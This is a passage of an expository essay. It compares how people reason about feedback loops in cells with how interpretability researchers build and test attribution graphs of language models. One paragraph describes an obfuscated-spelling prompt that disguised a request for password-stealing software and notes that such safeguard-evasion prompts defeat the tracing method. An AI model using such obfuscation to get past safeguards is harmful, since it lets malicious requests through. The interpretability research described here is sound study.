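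Lack of motivation did not explain the errors either. Cronin and colleagues told 32 undergraduates that they could leave once all their answers were right, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16 per cent were right about the fullest minute and 13 per cent about the emptiest, slightly fewer than in a group with no incentive. The experimenter then marked the wrong answers and let the students try again. After six attempts, 81 and 84 per cent were right, and nobody improved after the seventh. Some of the later successes may have come from ruling out wrong minutes rather than from understanding. Gonzalez (2017) still described the error as robust and difficult to overcome.

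In an even simpler task, 37 students had to say how many people are in a shop after each of the first five minutes if ten enter and five leave every minute. Eighteen got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, giving the net flow instead of the total. In a final experiment, 282 graduate students drew the number of people in the shop over time. Only 54 per cent drew the right shape, and 71 per cent of the wrong curves had the same shape as the inflow or the net flow. Cronin and colleagues call this habit of matching the total to the flow the correlation heuristic.

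A reader who brought the same habit to a diagram of Goodwin's loop, and assumed that each amount follows the shape of its input, would draw X, Y and Z peaking together. This would miss the lags that let the loop oscillate.

### Tracing arrows one at a time

A reader of a wiring diagram usually has no graph of the flows and has to follow the arrows. The nearest mechanical equivalent is looking at a drawing of a pulley system and working out how a given part moves when someone pulls the rope. Mary Hegarty explains in *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning* that people imagine the machine moving in stages rather than all at once. They take longer to judge a pulley that is further along the chain from the rope, and they look at the part in question and the parts before it, but not the parts after it. People with weaker spatial ability make most of their mistakes on the later parts.

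Hegarty built a computer model of this process for a system with two pulleys, a weight and five sections of rope. The model works out the motion of each part from that of a neighbour and holds the results in a limited memory. With room for four items it reached the weight, but with room for three it stopped partway unless it discarded each part once nothing further depended on it. Pencil notes on the diagram helped people in a similar way. Those with weaker spatial ability made fewer mistakes if they wrote notes, although only about half of the people allowed to write them did.

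Hegarty warns that some machines cannot be divided up like this, and a feedback loop is a clear case. By the time the reader reaches the last component, the first one has changed, so every earlier conclusion needs revising. Discarding finished parts does not help, because each component always affects another that still needs updating. Notes made in pencil are also out of date after one trip round the loop.

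Tracing also gives the direction of each change but not its size, so readers cannot use it to tell a version of Goodwin's loop that settles from one that oscillates.

Even exact sizes are not enough if the reader still takes the components in turn. Suppose X activates Y and Y represses X:

dX/dt = 10/(1 + Y²) − X

dY/dt = X − Y

The steady state has both proteins at 2. Suppose a reader starts with Y at 1 and lets each protein finish changing before turning to the next:

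| Trip round the loop | X settles at | Y follows to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The swings widen until X jumps between about 9.9 and 0.1, so the network seems to oscillate. In the equations, both proteins change at the same time, and the rise in Y turns X back long before X reaches 5. Linearization shows that each swing after a small disturbance is less than 1 per cent as large as the one before. The network settles at 2, as Othmer's proof for two-step loops implies.

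People also use shortcuts instead of tracing. Hegarty's *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* describes people who began by imagining each gear in a row turning, noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, and then applied that rule. Munoz Rubke et al. (2025), in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, likewise treat mechanical reasoning as a mixture of mental simulation, beliefs and rules of thumb. Multiplying the signs around a loop in a wiring diagram is a reliable rule of this kind, but it shows only whether the loop is positive or negative.

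Familiarity may matter too. People do badly when asked whether water will pour from a wide glass and a narrow one at the same angle. If they close their eyes and tilt an empty or imaginary glass, they are almost always right. Hegarty takes this as evidence that mental simulation can draw on knowledge people cannot put into words. Nobody has handled proteins the way they handle glasses, so a biologist who imagines a network probably has much less experience to draw on.

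### A task with a feedback loop

One of Booth Sweeney and Sterman's tasks included feedback. A factory tries to keep 50,000 units in its warehouse, but it takes four weeks to change its production rate. Orders suddenly rise from 10,000 to 11,000 units a week. For four weeks the factory ships 1,000 units a week more than it makes, so the warehouse loses 4,000. Production must then rise above 11,000 long enough to replace the lost units before it settles at 11,000.

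The average score was 41 per cent. Only 44 per cent of the students drew production rising above orders. Most raised it to the new level of orders and stopped there, which would leave the warehouse permanently 4,000 units short. Some students received a description that also said the firm adjusts production to close any gap between actual and desired stock. They scored about the same as the others, 43 per cent compared with 44 per cent, so the students' difficulty was probably not that they had overlooked the loop.

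The factory is a negative loop with a delay, much like a protein that represses its own gene, but the students read a description of it and had no arrows to follow. *Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class* (Jensen, 2005) used the bathtub and a task closer to biology, about rabbits and foxes. Jensen divided both tasks into the separate pieces of knowledge they require and tested first-semester engineering students on each. The results largely matched what the students should have learned in school mathematics. None of these experiments asked biologists to predict the behaviour of a network of genes or proteins. Specialists might do better on familiar networks, although the MIT students made errors about a bathtub despite their technical training.

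### Displays that add time or conditions

A better picture can show some of what people cannot work out in their heads. A genetic toggle switch with two equally strong repressors, u and v, illustrates the choices of picture.

A time course plots each amount against time. If u starts at 3 and v at 1, the curves show that u becomes dominant and how long that takes, but not that v would become dominant if the starting amounts were reversed. A phase portrait plots u against v and draws the paths from many starting points. It shows that whichever starts higher ends up dominant, but not how quickly the network moves along each path. A signal-response curve could plot the steady amounts of u against the production rate of v. It would show the range of rates over which the switch has two stable states, but not how the amounts change over time.

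| Display | What it adds to a wiring diagram | What it costs | Variables it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time course | delays, peaks and speed | a new graph for each signal, starting state and set of constants | one curve per component, readable for perhaps six |
| Phase portrait | where each starting state leads | loses speed; other components must be constant or very fast | two |
| Signal-response curve | thresholds and hysteresis | loses time; needs many signal levels, approached from both directions | one output and one signal |
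| Animation | the order and timing of changes | the viewer must remember earlier moments | probably one or two at a time |
| Interactive simulation | the effect of changing a constant | needs a full model, and shows one run at a time | every component, but only a few constants |

The limits for time courses and animation are rough estimates because they depend on the reader and the design. Measuring a signal-response curve can take considerable laboratory work. Sha and colleagues, for example, needed two sets of frog-egg extracts at each cyclin concentration.

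A time course helps only if it plots the quantity readers need to judge. The students in the shop experiment had accurate time courses of people entering and leaving, and most still misjudged the number inside. A biologist who plots a gene's activity over time should also plot the amount of its protein, since readers are unlikely to work it out correctly.

Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002), in *Animation*, argue that animations are often too complex or too fast for viewers to perceive accurately. They add that people tend to think of continuous events as a series of separate steps, which fits Hegarty's observations of how people work through a pulley system. *Static vs. Animated Visual Representations for Science Learning*, by Kaye, Small and colleagues, says that the review by Tversky and colleagues attributes the apparent successes of animation to other advantages, such as the chance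 to interact or extra information that the still pictures lacked. A fair comparison therefore needs an animation and still pictures with the same content. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia advise that carefully chosen still frames usually work better, unless the changes are too complex to break into steps. For a network that adapts, the frames might show the moment before the signal rises, the peak of the response and the return.

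The number of variables also matters. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, found that animation gave people accurate intuitions about moving objects only when a single dimension of the motion mattered. Even two proteins that inhibit each other have two amounts that matter, so an animated wiring diagram with dozens of changing nodes is unlikely to convey much. This conclusion extrapolates from mechanics to biology, since the experiment did not test how people understand networks.

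Tversky and colleagues suggest that interactivity, such as letting viewers stop and replay an animation, may overcome some of these problems. But control alone may not be enough. In the eye-tracking experiment reported in *On line elaboration of a mental model during the understanding of an animation*, directing people's attention to the relevant features of an animation helped them learn how a device worked more than letting them control the animation did.

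An interactive simulation goes further than a replay because the reader can change the network. With a slider for k0 in the loop between R and E, a reader could watch a graded response become a one-way switch without predicting it. But the reader may still miss behaviour that appears only at other settings. Novak and Tyson's frog-egg model has 31 constants, and testing every combination of three values for each would take more than 600 trillion runs. In practice, the simulation's designer chooses a few constants for the reader to change, and that choice determines which behaviours the reader can find.

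## What an attribution graph of a language model holds fixed

Researchers who study language models also draw diagrams of parts joined by arrows. They have an advantage over biologists because they can read every number inside a running model and repeat a run exactly. But a model does too many calculations for anyone to follow, so they have to simplify it before they can draw it, which removes some of what determines the output.

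Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The running total for a token is called its residual stream. Each layer has two main parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head gives every available token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 (an operation called softmax), and collects information from the tokens in those proportions. The weights make up the head's attention pattern. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately, using many simple units called neurons. The model also rescales the numbers at various points, which is called normalization. After the last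 layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token.

### Building the graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe how they build attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neurons make poor parts for a diagram because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using units that are easier to interpret, called features. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If its total input is above a threshold, it becomes active and adds to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. Training favoured accurate imitation with few active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features,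 with an average of 88 active per token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, such as texts containing the word "digital".

To build a graph for one prompt, they then take five steps:

1. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
2. They run the original model on the prompt, record every attention pattern and every number used for normalization, and treat these as constants from then on.
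3. They calculate how far the features' output differs from that of the real MLPs at each layer and token, and add the difference back as an error term. The result, which they call the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. They calculate the edges. The edge from a source s to a target t is A = a·w, where a is the activation of s and w is the weight with which the output of s reaches t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
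5. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens.

When attention and normalization are held constant, the only steps between one feature and the next are multiplication by fixed numbers and addition, so a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose one source has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.4, and an error term adds 0.3. The edges are 1.5, −0.8 and 0.3, and the target's input is 1.0. If the target's threshold is 0.6, it is active. The graph shows how much each source contributed, which a cell's wiring diagram does not.

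For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's initial, and from there to features that promote "DAG". When the researchers reversed the activation of the features for one of these words in the original model, the features for its initial became weaker, as the graph predicts.

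Pruning makes a graph readable but loses part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness as the fraction of the input to its important nodes that comes from nodes the graph shows. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. Pruning it with their default settings left 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70.

### Frozen attention

An attribution graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention heads moved it. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

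In some cases, leaving out why the model attended to a particular word removes the main part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The graph has edges from the features on the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It shows that the model repeated the name because it attended to it, but not why it attended to that word rather than "visiting" or "sad". Studies of much smaller models had already found that some attention heads, called induction heads, attend to whatever came after the previous occurrence of the current token, in this case "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards for this example.

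The researchers found the same problem when they asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended (1776, 1945 or 1865). Haiku correctly answered B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options and to a feature on the tokens just after it, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In a separate search, the researchers found three features that seem to mark the correct answer to such questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They write that in many cases like these, the missing explanation of attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

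Ameisen and colleagues call the relation between the local replacement model and the original "similar in spirit to a Taylor approximation", which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. The comparison is loose, because even a tangent matches the function's slope as well as its value, and freezing attention removes part of the slope. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which uses the same construction, notes that the direct effects in the graph are exact but leave out a feature's effect on attention patterns.

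A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a score of 2 and the only other token a score of 0. The softmax gives "Sally" a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. If the information from "Sally" would add 10 to a logit at full weight, it adds 8.8. Suppose also that the whole score of 2 comes from a feature that marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt, and that someone removes this feature:

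| Method of calculation | Contribution of "Sally" to the logit |
|---|---|
| Full model | 5.0 |
| Tangent | 6.7 |
| Frozen attention | 8.8 |

The tangent underestimates the fall, and the calculation with frozen attention gives no fall. If the feature weakened only slightly, the tangent would be almost exact, but the frozen calculation would still give no change.

### Suppressed features and error terms

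The graph contains only active features, but a model's answer can also depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that promote replies such as "I can't answer that". When a question mentions someone the model has information about, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress these refusal features, and the model answers. The suppressed features do not appear in the graph, so it does not show that the answer depended on suppressing them. A biologist's wiring diagram includes inactive components too. The diagram of a genetic toggle switch, for example, shows both repressors even though one is nearly absent at any moment.

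Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known name such as Michael Jordan and the other about an unknown name such as "Michael Batkin". They looked at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair, including those suppressed in the other. Comparing prompts works if a researcher already suspects what to compare, but a transcoder has millions of inactive features. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to image generators and traces a feature's total input before the threshold. This can explain why a feature is inactive, but the researcher still has to choose the feature first.

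Error terms are the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder failed to imitate. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph cannot show what produced them. The average imitation error was about 11.5 per cent for the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku's. Error terms can dominate a graph when the prompt is unusual. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software by scrambling its spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The method is therefore likely to explain least about prompts that differ most from the transcoder's training text, and many attempts to get round a model's safeguards are such prompts.

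A graph also explains only one output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that a model may recognize a toxic quotation in a report and still predict a harmless next word, and that a graph of that word does not directly show how the model recognized the toxicity. They built a second graph for each prompt in the same way, but traced it back from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the residual stream, and compared the two. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the token's graph changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. For truthfulness, removing the probe's features also changed the token for a quarter of the prompts.

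### How closely the graph matches the model

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on its prompt because the error terms guarantee it. The outputs would match even if the transcoder were useless, with larger error terms, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran three other tests.

They first left out the error terms, let attention work normally, and compared the resulting most likely next token with the original model's. The two agreed on about 50 per cent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. This removed the easiest predictions, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used different prompts, a different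 model and a different type of transcoder, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the method has improved.

Next, they removed the features in a graph one at a time from the original model and measured how much each downstream feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts. A value of 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects by size in exactly the right order. The calculation ignores signs, so it does not test whether the graph shows correctly which effects are increases and which are decreases.

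The remaining test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The changes diverged more in size than in direction, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect frozen normalization is the reason. Transcoders with more features did slightly worse on this test, even though they imitated the MLPs better.

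In both tests that disturb features, the researchers also froze the original model's attention patterns. The figures of 0.72 and 0.8 therefore measure how well the graph describes a model whose attention cannot respond to the disturbance. Agreement with the model in normal use could well be lower, especially on prompts like the one about Aunt Sally.

The case studies have a similar weakness. The graph and the experiment use the same weights, so with attention frozen, removing a feature almost has to change the features it acts on directly, and only the indirect effects are a real test. Ameisen and colleagues say that they usually changed groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. To change the output, they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation instead of switching it off. They describe this validation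 as very coarse.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more generally that an explanation based on a transcoder primarily explains the transcoder, which stands in for the real model. Researchers who judge the transcoder by its outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that give the same outputs. Biologists had the same difficulty with the cyanobacterial clock, because a plausible gene loop could have produced the right rhythm without being the actual mechanism. The objection applies less to the interventions, because researchers perform them on the original model and measure its response.

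### Comparison with a network in a cell

An attribution graph looks like a wiring diagram, but it has more in common with a set of linearized equations.

| | Wiring diagram of a cell | Linearized equations | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | many conditions | near one steady state | one prompt and one output |
| Strength of each link | missing | included | included |
| Feedback loops | can contain them | can contain them | cannot contain them |
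| Main omissions | strengths, speeds and starting amounts | behaviour far from the steady state | changes in attention, suppressed features |

Linearized equations and attribution graphs are both local, and neither shows what sets the connection strengths. In the PC-12 cells that Santos and colleagues studied, ERK's effect on Raf was negative with one growth factor and positive with another, because of proteins outside the diagram. The attention pattern has a similar role in a language model. Part of the connection between two features runs straight through the residual stream and has the same weight for every prompt. The rest runs through attention heads, and its strength changes with the attention pattern.

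Ameisen and colleagues tried to draw a single diagram that holds for all prompts, using only the constant part of each connection. Many of the strongest links joined features with no obvious relation. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which has no effect in practice. The diagram became much clearer when the researchers kept only features active on simple addition problems, but it then applied only to addition. Outside addition, they usually found the general connections hard to understand.

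The comparison with biology breaks down at feedback loops, because a standard forward pass has none. A feature can affect only later layers, and only at the same token or later ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines these graphs as "weighted acyclic digraphs", meaning networks of one-way links in which no path returns to its start. The computation behind a single graph therefore cannot include an oscillator or a switch with memory. Because features have thresholds, a small change to the prompt can cause an abrupt change in the output, as with Tyson and colleagues' buzzer. But there is no hysteresis, since the model calculates the same logits for a prompt whatever it processed before. The speeds that matter so much in a cell have no counterpart either, because the layers always run in the same order.

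The absence of loops also makes the graph easier to analyse. To find a node's influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues add up the strengths of every path between them, including paths with many steps. If M is the table of scaled link strengths, the total is

M + M² + M³ + …

where each power covers the paths with that number of steps. In an attribution graph the sum stops after a limited number of terms, because no path can have more steps than the layers allow. With a feedback loop, paths could go round forever, and the sum would have no last term.

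A transformer carries out over a series of layers what a cell would do by going round a loop. Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the partner of Copenhagen. When they imitated each layer separately, they found a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. They also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other from layer to layer. This is like the loop between R and E, except that each trip round uses new layers and the process has to stop at the last one. The cross-layer transcoder merges the repeated Copenhagen features into a few in the first layer. Its graph is shorter and easier to read but leaves out the mutual reinforcement, so it misrepresents the original model if that model works this way.

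Loops can arise when a model's output becomes part of its input, as when a chatbot writes a reply one token at a time. Each new token requires another forward pass, and an attribution graph covers only one pass.

### Explaining attention patterns

Researchers have made the most progress on explaining why a head attends where it does. A head calculates its scores by multiplying numbers from the token that is collecting information (the query) by numbers from the token that might supply it (the key). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) treats each token's numbers as a sum of features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, so the paper lists the largest. It also calculates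 how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

This second calculation is impractical with transcoders, because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues instead used features that describe the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer of heads. However, the steps through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so the results may be more specific to the prompt under study.

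For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the researchers found two stages. At the first "Sally", heads that connect first names with a preceding title carry over the information that the previous word was "Aunt", and a feature then marks the token as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers weakened the aunt-or-uncle feature only where it affected the scores of between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers suspect they had to alter so many heads because others start attending when some stop. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, altering fewer than half as many had the same effect.

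In the multiple-choice example, the attention heads that led to the answer B attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and attend more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the connections leading from the question.

Another of their examples shows what a graph can miss when it leaves out attention. They asked Haiku two yes-or-no questions, whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. In both cases, the features that led to the answer received strong input from much the same kinds of features on the word "banana", so the edges did not explain why the answers differed. The two cases differed in which heads carried the information. One group of heads attends from the colour to the object when the two fit, and another does so when they clash. When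 the researchers replaced the yellow feature with a red one in the scores of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. They had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it does.

Kamath and colleagues explain a head's scores but do not fully explain its attention pattern. The softmax makes the attention each token receives depend on the scores of all the tokens, so a head may attend to one token mainly because every other token has a low score. Their method lists the contributions that lower a score, but researchers still have to pick out the important ones by hand.

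Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) include this competition in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, needs only one forward pass and no replacement model. It splits the input to a head into signals, each of which is the output of one earlier component in one direction that the head is sensitive to. It ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, and removes the highest-ranked ones until the weight falls below a set threshold. The removed signals are the explanation for that head, and the method then repeats this for the heads that produced them.

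Franco and colleagues tested their method on sentences that a model should complete with the name of the person who receives something. For Gemma-2 2B, the circuits had an average of 87 components and 215 links, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. They also had a language model write a short description of each signal, and counted a signal as interpretable if the description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. They found that 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. They acknowledge that the test is lenient, because a description can fit better than chance and still be poor. Their method also treats each MLP as a single component, so it does not explain the calculations that transcoders were designed to show.

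The results also show that a circuit found with one prompt may not apply to others. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for this task depended strongly on the order of the names, and in Pythia it changed with smaller differences in wording. A model given the task in four languages used many of the same components for each, so a diagram of the components alone would have looked much the same for all four, even though the signals between them often differed.

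Other work replaces or alters the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a substitute for attention layers from simpler heads, few of which are active at a time. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a public tool for building graphs with these heads and transcoder features for the model Qwen3-1.7B. Like the transcoder, the substitute imitates part of the original model, so its accuracy is open to the same questions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) avoids a substitute by training a model further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. Across ten attribution graphs, explaining 90 per cent of the connections between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary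 GPT-2. This simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

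## Testing a language model for interactions the graph hides

An attribution graph gives each source its own edge, so readers are likely to assume that the effects add up. Researchers can check this by changing something inside the model and running it again. They can remove one feature (ablation), remove several at once, change a feature's strength by degrees, or repeat the experiment on altered prompts. Each test can reveal something the ones before it miss.

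### Removing one feature

Suppose an attention head gives one token a score of 10 and the only other token a score of 0, and a single feature supplies the whole 10. After the softmax, the first token has a weight of 0.99995. Many methods estimate a feature's effect from the gradient, which is the slope of the output at the current point. The slope here is about 0.000045 per unit of score, so the estimate for all 10 units is about 0.00045. But removing the feature makes both scores 0 and lowers the weight to 0.5, so the real effect is about 1,100 times the estimate.

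The estimate fails because the softmax is saturated, meaning its curve is almost flat at a score of 10. In the earlier example with a score of 2, the tangent predicted a little over half of the fall. The estimate gets worse as a head attends more firmly to one token. If attention is frozen, neither a graph nor an ablation experiment shows any effect that works by changing attention, so the researcher has to let the model recalculate the attention patterns.

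### Removing several features

Removing one feature can also make it look less important than it is. Suppose a component is an OR gate with the output min(1, a + b), and features a and b both have the value 1. If either feature is missing, the other still brings the output to 1. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built this gate into a toy transformer with two attention heads, along with an AND gate, max(0, a + b − 1), and an ADDER gate that sums inputs of 1 and 1.5:

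| Gate | Nothing removed | First input removed | Second input removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The difference between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses measures the interaction between the inputs. For the ADDER gate, the separate losses add up to the joint loss of 2.5. For the OR gate, they add up to 0, although removing both inputs produces a loss of 1. For the AND gate, they add up to 2.

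A feature's threshold can create an AND gate. If a feature has a threshold of 0.6 and two incoming edges of 0.4, the graph shows each source supplying half of the input. But removing either source leaves 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off completely.

Testing every combination of nodes is impractical. A researcher could test all 1,485 pairs in a pruned graph with 55 nodes, but the graph has about 36 quadrillion possible groups. Ameisen and colleagues instead group by hand features that seem to play the same role, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and remove each group together. This is a sensible way to look for redundancy, but it finds redundancy only where the researcher's labels suggest it.

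### Gates in GPT-2

An OR gate is easier to find if the researcher starts from a run in which the answer is missing. GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If "Alice" replaces the second "John", the sentence no longer points to Mary. Chen and colleagues compared two interventions on pairs of prompts like these:

- Noising runs the original prompt and replaces one internal value with its value from the altered prompt. It finds every input to an AND gate, but it can miss inputs to an OR gate, because the other input keeps the output at 1.
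- Denoising runs the altered prompt and restores one value from the original. It finds every input to an OR gate, since restoring either input brings the output back to 1, but it can miss inputs to an AND gate.

Chen and colleagues therefore used both noising and denoising. They classed a link as AND if they found it only by noising, as OR if they found it only by denoising, and as ADDER if they found it by both. To check the labels, they removed one or two links into the same component and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Removing a second AND link made little further difference, removing a single OR link had little effect, and removing two ADDER links moved the predictions much more than removing one.

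The AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs. For example, a head that continues a repeated pattern needed input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that look at the previous token. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same job, as one would expect if they back each other up.

The proportions of the three gates depended on how Chen and colleagues searched for links. ACDC, which tests links one at a time and keeps every link above a threshold, found nearly equal numbers of each. EdgePruning, which learns which links to keep, found mostly ADDER links. It judges links individually, and the two links of an AND gate share the credit for one effect. Because the proportions differ between methods, they do not show how common each gate is in GPT-2. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two sets of links. If the denoising set is much smaller than the noising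 set, many ADDER links are labeled AND.

Chen and colleagues also tested whole circuits on three tasks. Removing a circuit found with both interventions reduced the model's performance more than removing an equally large one found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed less. But the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's output about equally well by themselves. A circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to reproduce the output, so this common test can't detect a missing backup.

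### Changing the strength

Removing an input shows only the two ends of a response curve, where the input is fully present or fully absent. The table below shows what happens when both inputs to a gate are turned down together. The additive column is (a + b)/2, and the last column uses an attention score of 10 times the strength.

| Strength | Additive | OR | AND | Saturated attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
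| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99995 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9994 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The three gates agree at strengths 1 and 0 and differ only in between. For the same reason, biologists measure a signal-response curve instead of comparing a cell with and without the signal. A mild intervention can also mislead, as in the attention column, where halving the score changes the weight by less than 1 per cent and wrongly suggests that the feature hardly matters.

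Setting a feature below zero, as Ameisen and colleagues often do, causes a different problem, because features are never negative in ordinary use. Setting a to −1 while b stays at 1 gives an output of 0 in both the OR gate and the AND gate, so a redundant feature looks essential and the experiment cannot distinguish the two gates. The reason to go below zero is that setting a feature to zero removes only the part of the model's representation that the transcoder captured. But a result at −1 needs to be compared with results at 0 and at intermediate strengths.

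### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt can reveal an interaction without forcing any internal value. Suppose a model can work out that a sentence is about France from either "Paris" or "the Eiffel Tower", so that the two act as an OR gate. Removing the "Paris" feature has no effect when the prompt mentions both, but it stops the model from identifying France when the prompt mentions only Paris, even though the feature and its weights are the same in both cases.

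It helps to change the prompt in two ways. If researchers reword it but keep the facts, an explanation meant to be general should still hold. If they change a fact, the output should change as the explanation predicts. The circuits that Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small would fail the first test because they depended strongly on the order of the names. Changing the prompt alters many features at once, so it cannot replace ablation.

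### Compensation by later layers

In an OR gate, the second input is already present when the first one disappears. Language models can also respond to a removal by changing what later layers do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, then compared the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's highest-ranked token with the fall in that logit after the replacement.

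If nothing else changed, removing a layer would lower a token's logit by the amount that layer had added. When middle layers were removed, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the loss. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading token and now lowered it less. For example, if an attention layer adds 10 to a logit and an MLP responds by subtracting 4, removing the attention layer lowers the logit by 6, not 10, because the MLP no longer subtracts its 4.

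In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found compensation in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the model predicted the right answer more strongly without the head. An average over many prompts can therefore be a poor guide to the one prompt that a graph describes.

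They also found that normalization may account for 30 per cent of the repair. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which a head supplies 0.5. If removing the head makes the divisor 2 per cent smaller, the logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79. It falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. An attribution graph holds the divisor constant, so it leaves out this effect.

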